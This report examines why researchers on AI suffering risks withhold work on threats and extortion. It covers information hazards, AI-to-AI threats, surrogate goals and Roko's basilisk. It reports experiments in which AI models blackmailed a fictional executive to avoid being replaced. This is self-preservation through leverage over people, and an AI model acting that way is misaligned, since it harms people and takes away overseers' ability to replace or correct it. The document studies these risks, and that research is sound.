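# Why researchers on AI suffering risks hold back work on threats and extortion, and whether this hides how far they differ from extinction-focused researchers

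## What are suffering risks and information hazards, and who studies AI threats?

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of future events that would cause suffering on an enormous scale. A small number of researchers study how such events could come about and how to prevent them. Many of them regard threats and extortion by advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a leading cause, and they have been cautious about what they publish on it. Most AI safety researchers who think about the far future worry mainly about human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future, so this report calls their work "extinction-focused".

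### Suffering risks and extinction risks

Two definitions of s-risk are in use. The early one appears in *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI. The entry defines an s-risk as a risk of intense suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst*, an invitation to a six-week course starting in February 2026, uses much the same wording.

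The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, gives the later definition. The Center, the main research group in this field, last edited the essay in August 2019. The essay defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. That expectation includes only suffering that present action can influence.

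The two definitions can give different results. Suppose we expect the future to contain a billion times as much suffering as Earth's whole past. An event that added a thousand times the past total would meet the early definition, but it would hardly count under the later one because it would equal only a millionth of the suffering we already expected.

If a disaster kills every human being and leaves an empty universe, all the good lives that people could have lived are lost, but no human suffers afterwards. In Althaus and Gloor's example of an s-risk, humanity survives, but an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. Happy beings outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one, yet the suffering is vast. Althaus and Gloor count this as an s-risk but not as an existential risk, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002 for outcomes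 that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The LessWrong entry, however, treats s-risks as a kind of existential risk, on the grounds that they too curtail that potential.

How much weight people give each danger depends partly on their ethics. Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering special or overriding moral weight. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes two kinds. On some of these views, an increase in suffering is acceptable only in return for a much greater amount of good, while on others, such as negative utilitarianism, no amount of good makes up for certain kinds of suffering. For people who hold either kind of view, preventing extinction is not obviously good. Althaus and Gloor compare it to buying lottery tickets whose possible outcomes are all the futures humanity might have,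 a few utopian and some terrible. Buying is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds the buyer's own exchange rate between the two.

Other moral views also give reasons to prevent s-risks, since nearly all of them count severe suffering as bad. But DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and a classical utilitarian who expects the future to go well may reasonably prioritize preventing extinction.

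### Threats, extortion and acausal blackmail

The suffering in an s-risk could be a side effect of a large project, as it is in factory farming, or it could occur in nature without anyone's involvement. Researchers call an s-risk "agential" when an intelligent being causes the suffering on purpose, a category that includes threats.

A threat is an announcement that the speaker will do harm unless the target complies. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice wants Bob out of the local market and announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves. This is extortion if carrying out the threat would bring Alice nothing apart from its effect on how people behave. If Bob refuses and Alice goes ahead, she loses $100 and his business suffers, so both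 are worse off than if she had never made the threat.

Extortion can look much like hard bargaining, since in both cases one side demands something and names the consequence of refusal. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis on a website about s-risks, treats the basic payoffs as equivalent but finds that giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, whereas striking a successful bargain attracts more trade.

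*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), the research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, models a threat as a game between a Threatener and a Target. If the Threatener makes no threat, both sides get 0. If it makes a threat and the Target gives in, the Target loses 5 and the Threatener gains 5. If the Target refuses, the Threatener carries out the threat, which leaves the Target down 10 and the Threatener down 2.

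This game has two stable outcomes in which each side plays a fixed strategy. In one, the Threatener makes a threat and the Target gives in. In the other, the Threatener makes no threat because the Target would refuse. The Threatener does not carry out a threat in either outcome. Both sides lose when they expect different outcomes. The Threatener makes a threat expecting the Target to give in, but the Target refuses, having expected its firmness to deter the threat.

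The same thing could happen between machines. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an AI system that controls important financial or economic resources, which gives other AI systems an incentive to extort it. If the system has learned what humans value and acts on their behalf, the most effective threat may be to harm those humans, for example by killing people, even if they have no part in the dispute.

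Acausal blackmail is extortion without communication, in which each party acts on its prediction of the other's reasoning. It derives from acausal trade. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes how two agents can each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if neither can contact the other or has direct evidence that the other exists. The idea of acausal trade grew out of a puzzle about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Two players who know they reason alike might each conclude, without communicating, that cooperating is the better choice.

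In the blackmail version, one AI system predicts that a second will work out what harm the first would do if refused, and the second complies because of that reasoning alone. This requires each system to model the other well enough. Researchers dispute whether any real agent could be extorted this way, and *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post for people frightened by the idea, says firmly that it does not work on humans.

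Suffering-focused researchers pay particular attention to threats because a target's compassion can give a threatener leverage. An AI system that is indifferent to suffering would cause it only as a by-product of something else, but a threatener has a reason to look for whatever the target most wants to avoid. If the target cares about the suffering of others, the threatener will threaten to cause that suffering, even without valuing cruelty for its own sake. The more the target cares, the better the threat works. Althaus and Gloor raised this possibility in 2016, suggesting that when only one side in a conflict is compassionate, a threat to bring about terrible states of affairs could serve as an extortion tactic.

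The game above shows a weak point in the argument. A successful threat transfers resources without causing the threatened suffering, so threats produce an s-risk only if somebody carries them out, even though doing so harms them too. DiGiovanni grants that an AI system would have an incentive to avoid this result, because it leaves every party worse off, but he replies that rational parties have the same incentive to avoid war and sometimes fight anyway. Clifton draws on the standard explanations for why they fight, chiefly that each side has private information it gains by misrepresenting and that neither can credibly promise to keep to a settlement. Much of the case for treating threats as a priority depends on whether very capable AI systems would overcome these obstacles, which is an open question.

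### Information hazards

The vocabulary for discussing dangerous knowledge comes largely from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. This definition excludes the harm done by lies and mistakes. The paper catalogues types of information hazard but does not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so the fact that research fits one of its categories does not by itself show that the research should be withheld.

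Data hazards come from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without such details. Someone with the right training who hears that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and even just knowing that something is possible can make an attempt more likely to succeed.

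An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm, and a discussion that singles out the most potent ones shortens that search. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress a topic often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

Information can also hurt the person who holds it by making them a target, which Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard." In his example, Stalin's second wife apparently killed herself, but the authorities attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors who had declined to sign the false death certificate were later condemned in a trial supposedly about something else, and executed.

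Information can also harm the person who learns it by exposing her to blackmail. Blackmail can take place only if the target knows that the blackmailer has something on her, so learning of the threat puts her in his power. Bostrom classes this as a "commitment hazard", the risk that learning something weakens one's ability to commit credibly to a course of action.

### The groups that study these risks

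The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began in 2011 as a student group in Switzerland. Under its earlier name, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), it did exploratory work on risks of astronomical suffering, much of it by the writer Brian Tomasik. In its 2022 review, CLR says it coined the term "s-risks" in 2016, but the essay by Althaus and Gloor credits Tomasik with essentially coining it in 2013. In 2017 the group began sharing its work with other researchers concerned with the long-term future, which led to a series of workshops in 2019.

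FRI was closely tied to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity rooted in effective altruism, the movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. Until 2019 the organisation had many projects besides s-risk research. It dropped them that year, when it also produced its written guidelines on communication, and took the name CLR in 2020. Older documents can therefore mislead newcomers. For example, one edition of Clifton's agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, still circulates under EAF's name, although CLR presents the same agenda as its own.

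CLR has done most of the work on threats between AI systems. In 2022, Jesse Clifton led its seven-member team on AI conflict, and a few colleagues worked on decision theory, forecasting and related subjects. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organisation, has a broader remit. Its list of worst-case scenarios includes competing AI systems trying to coerce each other, as well as entrenched dictatorship, sadistic misuse of technology and the abuse of artificial sentient beings.

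### Three reasons a piece of research may not be public

An outsider who finds little published on a subject cannot tell why from that alone. Researchers may be withholding finished or usable work because they judge its release harmful. They may have put it into restricted circulation, sharing it with chosen readers but not on the public internet. Or they may never have finished it. Only withholding is clear evidence of caution, since people also share drafts privately to get comments, and unfinished work is normal in any research group.

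In a footnote to its review of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says it has left much of its research unpublished because it thinks drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful. This is deliberate withholding, but the footnote is about s-risks in general and does not mention extortion. CLR also reports sharing internal documents with individual outside researchers to whom they were relevant. Two of its own researchers had many ideas they had not yet written up, which CLR counts as a shortcoming.

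Unpublished work can also become public later. The best-known proposal for making threats less dangerous is the surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal given to an AI system so that threats target that goal instead of what people value. For instance, if Bob's AI agent cares as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on hostile advertisements, she can threaten to burn the money instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann described it in a public blog post in 2017. Anyone who had counted unpublished work in 2016 as suppressed would have had to remove this proposal from the count within about a year.

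This report covers why suffering-focused researchers have been so careful about publishing on threats and extortion, and whether that care makes their work look more like extinction-focused research than it is.

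## How could publishing research on threats make threats more likely?

The Center on Long-Term Risk says it is careful in how it communicates about s-risks, even though this limits its outreach. If research on threats is published, a person or an AI system might learn something useful for making threats, or the targets might become easier to threaten after reading it.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a threatener gains 100 if the target complies and loses 30 by carrying out the threat if the target refuses. The threatener also loses 5 by setting up the threat in either case. If p is the probability that the target complies, the expected value of the threat to the threatener is 100p − 30(1 − p) − 5 = 130p − 35, which is positive only if p is above about 0.27.

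If a published article convinces potential targets that threats of this kind are serious, p might rise from 0.2 to 0.3. The value of the threat then goes from −9 to +4, so a threatener who would have left these targets alone has a reason to act. If the article instead teaches targets to refuse, p might fall from 0.3 to 0.2, and the threat is no longer worth making. Whether publication helps or harms therefore depends on which readers it changes. One article can have both effects on different people, and a threatener who can tell them apart will threaten those who have become more compliant.

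Suffering-focused researchers care mainly about threats that are carried out. In the example, nobody makes a threat when p is below 0.27, so nobody suffers. At 0.3 the threatener makes the threat, and the target refuses seven times in ten. At 0.9 the target refuses only one time in ten, so the threatener usually gets its way without doing the harm. By this measure, an article could do the most harm by making firm targets waver. The example assumes that the threatener always carries out the threat after a refusal. A threatener that bluffed would save the 30, but targets who suspected a bluff would comply less often.

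### Giving people and AI systems ideas

The simplest worry is that a text about threats gives a reader the idea of making one. The reader could be a person or an AI system trained on the text. In the worked example, a ready-made idea saves the threatener some of the 5 it spends on setting up. Even if it saved all 5, the level of compliance needed to make the threat worthwhile would fall only from 0.27 to 0.23. The idea matters much more if the threatener would never have thought of it alone.

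Kat Woods thinks this is unlikely. In *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she praises the motive behind the worry but argues that the benefits of open discussion far outweigh the risk. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human.

She first argues that conventional threats take fewer resources and work better. If someone told the president of the United States that an astronomical number of simulated beings would be tortured unless he obeyed, he would think the speaker was crazy and ignore the threat. A threat to an identifiable American whose fate could affect his chances of re-election would worry him far more. Even a philosopher who takes simulated beings seriously has a family, a career and a body, which anyone willing to torture simulated beings would also be willing to threaten.

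Woods also argues that a superintelligence will not need our help to think of threats. She compares the worry to a snail's fear of giving humans ideas about slime. Such a system will have read the whole internet, and threatening what people care about most is an ancient and obvious idea. People have threatened one another with eternal torment for millennia, and drug cartels, terrorist organisations and authoritarian regimes routinely threaten their victims' loved ones.

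Finally, she argues that a small, closed circle is unlikely to solve any complex risk. She thinks progress on s-risks has not been massive or clear, and even if it had been, she would not want to stake the future on the judgement of a few researchers. When a problem is this uncertain, she wants more people trying different strategies.

The argument about conventional threats is about human targets, but the target in Baumann's scenario is an AI system that manages resources on people's behalf. The system has no career to lose, so a threatener would look for whatever it does value. Woods's point still has some force, because Baumann's own example of an effective threat, killing the people the system serves, is fairly conventional.

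Her claim that threats are obvious is hard to dispute for the general idea, but weaker for details such as which kinds of agent give in or what makes a threat believable. A superintelligence could presumably work these out too, but less capable systems may come first, and people may use them to make threats. How much a published analysis would help those people depends on how much they and their systems could work out without it.

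One commenter on the post found merit in the arguments but said they were not new and had plausible counterarguments. The commenter was unsure whether more openness would do good or harm, and would keep roughly the current level of caution, with a little more on some points and a little less on others.

The commenter objected mainly to how Woods had gone about publishing. When many people can each publish on their own, the one who does will tend to be the one who most underestimates the danger, which is known as the unilateralist's curse. The commenter advised Woods to talk privately with people who were more worried, find out how opinion was spread, and take the post down in the meantime if she had not already done so. Publishing is hard to undo. Public debate may also lean towards openness, because worried people cannot give their reasons without discussing the material they want to keep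 quiet. Someone who appears to be Woods replied that she had already spoken privately to a number of people, that none of them had changed her mind, and that she would love to hear counterarguments.

*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* supports the commenter's position. An "exfohazard" is information that does harm by spreading, whether or not it hurts the person who knows it. In the post's example, a researcher hears a colleague describe a possible exfohazard, finds the idea preposterous, and considers publishing a refutation. But even a roughly correct picture of AI risk would look unconvincing to nearly everyone else. If researchers felt free to publish whatever they thought harmless, the one who was right could not rely on the others to keep quiet.

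This is a good reason to consult people before publishing, but if the most worried person always decides, harmless work will stay private too, and outsiders cannot judge counterarguments that nobody will state. In the exchange under Woods's post, for example, the commenter mentions plausible counterarguments without giving any. A cautious person with good arguments would do this, but someone with weak arguments might too.

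### Drawing attention to a known option

Woods's argument from obviousness does not address attention hazards, which can arise even when an idea is already public. Bostrom suggests that the "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how promising it is, so lively discussion may point a threatener towards it. A threatener who knows that people fear for their families still has to choose among many possible threats and targets. Specialists who agree in print on which threats are the most dangerous make that choice easier.

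However, a very capable AI system could search through the options with little effort and without anyone's help. Her argument about conventional threats that take few resources also applies here, because a threatener who learns of an exotic threat may still find an ordinary one better. An organisation that announces it is withholding research can also attract attention to that research by hinting that it is important, although a general announcement does not reveal which ideas matter. The worry is therefore strongest for work that ranks or compares threats, and weaker for work that merely mentions that AI systems might make them.

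### What AI systems learn from text about AI

Some experiments on AI systems are relevant to the worry that published research could give them ideas. Developers first train a large language model to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then train it to act as an assistant (post-training). If most of the AI systems described in the pretraining text lie or seize power, the model might do the same when it acts as an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions.

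*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with material about AI and unfavourable portrayals of other intelligent non-humans filtered out. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems facing a difficult choice behaved badly in the third version's documents and well in the fourth's.

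The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a short scenario with two possible actions. The bad action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching artificial documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

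| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make models behave worse. But the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, including general discussion of AI, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of gloomy writing. Adding millions of documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of bad actions by only six percentage points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. After post-training, the model trained on those documents chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. But the increase lasted through post-training in some versions where the researchers added the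 documents only near the end of pretraining.

Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, and it persisted after post-training. At that stage, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues note that they trained only one model per condition because of the cost, that the models were far behind the best available, and that choosing between two written options shows an inclination to do harm rather than an ability to do it.

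The researchers added about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of artificial documents to the main pretraining stage. A thousand papers on threats, at 20,000 tokens each, would contain 20 million tokens, or 1/250 as many. So a small specialist literature is unlikely to shift a model's general inclinations by volume alone.

A few detailed papers could still teach a model how to do something, which the experiment did not test. Similarly, Tice and colleagues think developers may still need to filter out text about monitoring a model's reasoning, because it could help a model work out when somebody is watching. Detailed analysis of how to make a threat succeed would raise the same concern. For a model's general inclinations, however, their results favour adding good examples over silence. Many of their most effective documents described an AI system that considered a harmful action and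 decided against it.

### Blackmail in simulations

Experiments on AI blackmail test more directly whether models need specialist research to think of extortion. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic put each of 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model was told to promote American interests. It then read emails showing that the firm was moving away from that goal and that an executive named Kyle planned to replace the model that same day. Other emails showed that Kyle was having an affair.

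The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail would look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board in time. The researchers did not instruct the models to blackmail anyone. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, DeepSeek-R1 79%, and GPT-4o 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed him with the same prompt.

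Other versions of the scenario helped to show what triggered the blackmail. When the replacement shared the model's goals, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1's rate fell to about zero. When the models faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals, none of the 16 blackmailed him. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, along with two other safety rules, lowered its rate from 96% to 37%.

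These rates do not predict how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the prompts to make its own models misbehave, and at the time it knew of no such case outside experiments. It is also unclear to what extent the models thought the scenario was a test. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was in a test. Anthropic cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

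In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later investigated for Anthropic what had caused the behaviour. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded it or whether it had spread from training for other skills, but concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the blackmail scenario required the model to act through software tools. Without suitable training, they suggest, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs typically do in such stories, a pattern it most likely learned from science fiction.

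Two results support this account. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In the blackmail test, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AI systems, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers also found that teaching reasons worked better than showing good behaviour alone. Training on scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant did not misbehave, reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training responses also explained the ethical reasons.

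Anthropic's public summary was firmer. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company wrote on X that it believed the original source of the blackmail was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The experiments do not quite establish that, because stories about AI behaving well might suppress blackmail even if stories about evil AI had not caused it.

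The experiments show most clearly that models can arrive at simple blackmail without specialist help, which supports Woods. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenario, so those models could not have copied it. None of these experiments compared a model trained on technical work about extortion with one that was not. They also covered only AI systems that make threats. Training text could equally affect how an AI system responds to threats, and in the worked example the target's response determines whether a threat benefits whoever makes it.

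### Making targets worth threatening

A blackmailer needs a target who knows about the threat, so in some conflicts ignorance is an advantage. Bostrom illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A blindfolded driver cannot judge when to swerve, and an opponent who sees the blindfold has good reason to give way. Someone who has never considered a certain kind of threat has a similar protection, which an article explaining why to take the threat seriously could remove.

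Published research on threats would most affect the people who care most about the possible victims. If someone threatens to harm simulated beings, readers who think such beings do not matter will still ignore the threat, but suffering-focused readers may become more willing to comply. An AI system designed to share their concern may also become more willing.

A threatener can explain its threat without help from published research, perhaps in one message, but the target may understand the threat and still not take it seriously, as Woods's imaginary president does. Researchers may be more convincing than the threatener because they have no interest in extortion. This is a problem for her argument about the president. If exotic threats fail because most people find them ridiculous, research that makes them look less ridiculous weakens a defence.

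Ignorance is an unreliable defence, however, because a target who first meets a threat during a crisis has had no chance to prepare. Someone who has read about the threat beforehand may have already decided to refuse. In Clifton's threat game, the peaceful outcome depends on the threatener expecting the target to refuse, so a policy of refusal has to be public, or at least visible to the threatener, to deter anyone. On this reasoning, a clear case for refusing should make threats less attractive, but a debate in which thoughtful people say they might give in would make them more attractive.

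### Reasoning about a threatener that sends no message

In acausal blackmail, the target complies because of its own reasoning about what the threatener would do. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help create it.

A threat of this kind cannot influence someone who never thinks about it. In the worked example, p is zero for such a target, and the threat is worth −35. A target who reasons about the threatener in enough detail might comply, which gives the threatener a motive it did not have before. Thinking about the subject is therefore hazardous, and so is publishing on it, because publication leads more people to think about it. Woods's arguments do not cover this case, since they concern a threatener who chooses a threat and tells the target about it.

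Critics can reply that the arrangement requires two very difficult predictions. The target has to know what the threatener would want and do, and the threatener has to know how the target would respond. A human with only a vague idea that some future AI system might make demands can't identify one threatener among the countless possible ones, some of which might demand the opposite. If the target has firmly decided never to comply with such threats, p is zero again, however much the target knows.

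That reply is reassuring about people, who cannot model a future superintelligence in any detail. Two advanced AI systems might predict each other much better, and human writing could influence how they reason about such threats. The experiments on training data and blackmail do not test whether this could make acausal blackmail work, so that question remains theoretical. For human readers, at least, general descriptions appear much less risky than attempts to work out a particular threatener's reasoning.

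### Showing where defences are weak

Research on defences can also help an attacker. Bostrom writes that the better a defender identifies its greatest weaknesses, the more useful its conclusions may be to an adversary. His main example is military research, where a country invents weapons and tactics, its enemies copy them through spying or observation, and the country then faces its own inventions in war.

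Researchers who propose a way to protect AI systems from threats have to explain when it works. With surrogate goals, for example, a careful author would describe when a threatener could get around the harmless goal and threaten something people value. That information helps developers improve the design, but a threatener could use it to choose a target.

But outside experts cannot find mistakes in a secret defence, and developers who have never heard of it cannot use it. Many defences against threats also work only if the threatener knows about them. If a threatener does not know that an AI system has a surrogate goal, it will have no reason to target that goal. Much the same applies to a policy of refusing to give in to threats. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for a list of unsolved weaknesses in existing systems than for the defence itself.

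Removing uncertainty can also hurt the threatener. Bostrom describes a kind of threat that the economist Thomas Schelling analysed, in which one side threatens to raise the risk of a disaster because causing it deliberately would do that side too much harm to be believable. A nuclear power might threaten to start small clashes that could escalate. Such a threat works only while nobody knows how a crisis would develop. If new research showed how the main actors would react, the threat could stop working.

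The timing of publication also matters. Bostrom writes that a country far ahead in military technology may be safer if it slows its research, because its discoveries eventually leak and make later wars more destructive. Research on AI threats might likewise do more good if it appears when developers are ready to build the defences, and more harm years earlier. But if researchers wait too long, developers may settle on a design before they learn how vulnerable it is.

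### Distressing readers

Some people find the subject frightening, which is a harm even if it makes no threat more likely. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* is a post written for frightened readers, which suggests that the problem is real but does not show how common the fear is.

Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* says that people often use the term "information hazard" without defining it and that some misuse it. The distinction between distress and misuse matters here because each calls for different precautions. A warning at the top of an article lets a vulnerable reader stop reading, but it does not stop a threatener from using the ideas. Bostrom uses "evocation hazard" for the risk that a vivid description sets off mental reactions that a dry account of the same events would not. An author worried about distress can therefore leave out graphic detail and still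 publish the argument.

Adults are free to read upsetting things, and accounts of war and torture are widely available, which is a fair objection to suppressing the whole subject. But fear could also make readers more likely to comply with threats. That would raise p in the worked example, so the reader's distress would benefit the threatener. This link is plausible but conjectural.

### How far hazardous information spreads

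Keeping research private protects people only if everyone who knows about it stays quiet. In its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) for staff, interns and collaborators, the AI company Conjecture calculates how likely that is. The policy covers research that could make AI more capable, not research on threats, but the same arithmetic applies to any secret. If 30 people know a secret and each has a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 74%. If each person's chance is 95%, the chance that all of them keep it falls to 21%, and at 90% it falls to 4%. Conjecture concludes that secrets will leak if everyone in the company knows them, so it shares them only with selected people.

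The calculation assumes that people are equally reliable and keep or break the secret independently. Under the same assumptions, a team of seven, each with a 95% chance of keeping a secret, would keep it about 70% of the time. Woods wants to involve more people, but each new researcher who may help to solve the problem also makes a leak more likely. Bostrom observes that serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts cranks because they fear for their reputations, so sensational publicity could also drive away some of the people she wants to recruit.

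The expected harm depends on how likely a leak is, who receives the information, whether they could have worked it out themselves, and how many potential defenders learn from it at the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for 2023 mention the spread of information hazards as one subject that Tristan Cook, a researcher there, might model. He had already published two detailed models, one about when to spend money on AI safety and the other about the chance of meeting alien civilisations.

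A May 2025 copy of Cook's Effective Altruism Forum profile lists no post with a model of information hazards. The latest post it lists, from January 2023, is about the effect of small donations. He may never have built the model, or he may have published it elsewhere. It may also have stayed inside the Center on Long-Term Risk for ordinary reasons, since the center said his earlier reports were mainly meant to guide its own priorities.

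## How have extinction-focused researchers handled acausal blackmail and other hazardous work?

Like suffering-focused groups, some extinction-focused researchers hold work back. The best-known attempt to suppress an idea about AI blackmail came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has long warned that AI could kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, later stopped publishing most of its research. Others worried about extinction have also proposed secrecy, usually for different reasons.

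### The Roko's basilisk episode

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument against Yudkowsky's proposal to build a superintelligent AI that would pursue human goals in a way that left room for moral progress. Roko reasoned that a highly moral AI would want people to create it as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who had known about the risk of human extinction but had not given all their disposable income to reducing it. People who foresaw this would have a reason to give before the AI existed. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind.

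The argument drew on Yudkowsky's own work in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. His "timeless decision theory" deals with cases such as a Prisoner's Dilemma between two players who know they reason alike. Roko applied similar reasoning to two agents who live at different times. The thought experiment is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument supposedly put people in danger.

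Yudkowsky replied angrily to Roko's post, partly in capital letters. He deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject from the site. One of his reasons was that the post could give people horrible nightmares. Roko had reported that the idea had already given them to someone at what is now MIRI. The other was that thinking about a distant blackmailer in enough detail could give it a motive to carry out its threat, though Yudkowsky doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew enough to succeed.

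Many outsiders took the ban as proof that Yudkowsky believed Roko. He denied this in later comments on Reddit. He wrote that he had been shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had immediately posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky considered Roko's version obviously wrong, but he feared that some unknown variant might work, and he saw no benefit to readers that could justify even a small risk. He also admitted that he had yelled at Roko "very foolishly".

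He gave this explanation years later, so it may be tidier than his thinking was at the time. But it fits the original comment fairly well. In 2010 he already thought it obvious that people should ignore all acausal blackmail, and he wanted a formal proof that a sound decision theory would recommend this.

### Why the argument fails

Most LessWrong users who commented on Roko's argument rejected it. Their main objection was that once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing people for what they did earlier, because punishment uses resources and cannot change how much anyone gave. People who expect the AI to realise this have no reason to obey.

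That objection is incomplete because some decision theories, including Yudkowsky's, allow an agent to keep a commitment even after keeping it stops being useful. Two such agents can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but an agent with this ability might also carry out a threat when doing so leaves it worse off.

In 2014, Yudkowsky also objected that a person would need strong evidence that the AI is not bluffing, since the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never had to use resources on punishment. A kidnapper can send a photograph of the hostage, but an AI that does not yet exist cannot send anything. Yudkowsky thought that nobody, himself included, knew enough to be vulnerable to this kind of blackmail even if they tried to be.

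A target can also commit to refusing every blackmailer, which removes the reason to threaten. But nobody has formally proved that any of these decision theories makes an agent refuse blackmail while still accepting beneficial trades. The failure of Roko's argument about humans therefore does not settle what might happen between two advanced AI systems that know how each other works.

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from true information, so an unsound argument does not qualify even if it frightens people. Yudkowsky's wider worry was that someone might find a sound variant. This makes his ban hard to evaluate, because users could not show that all variants fail without discussing them.

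He went further in 2014, writing that experts should never discuss such hazards, even to explain why a particular hazard would not work, because the explanation might help someone fix it. He reluctantly broke this rule by describing some of the obstacles to Roko's argument, and said he was keeping others to himself. If experts followed the rule strictly, they also could not reassure people the idea has already frightened.

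His claim that the subject has no upside is convincing for casual forum readers, who gain little from studying blackmail by hypothetical machines. It is less convincing for people who design AI systems. If those systems have to deal with other AI systems, their designers need to know whether a particular way of making decisions would give in to extortion.

### What the ban did

A few months after the ban, an anonymous editor of RationalWiki, an online encyclopedia, added a passage about the basilisk to its article on LessWrong. The editor inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that LessWrong users accepted the argument. The passage grew into its own article, and RationalWiki remained the main source on the subject for several years because LessWrong users could not discuss it on their own site. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine Slate called it the most terrifying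 thought experiment of all time.

By October 2015 the ban was no longer in force, and Rob Bensinger, a contributor to LessWrong, published a correction of the most common errors about the basilisk. LessWrong users had promptly rejected Roko's argument, contrary to the claim that they generally believed it. Another error was that the basilisk was a trick to frighten people into donating to AI research. Roko had wanted to stop people from building such an AI, and the websites that made this claim gave no example of anyone using the argument to raise money. Bensinger also complained that mocking articles made decision theory look like a hobby of one internet forum, although philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about how to make rational decisions in such cases.

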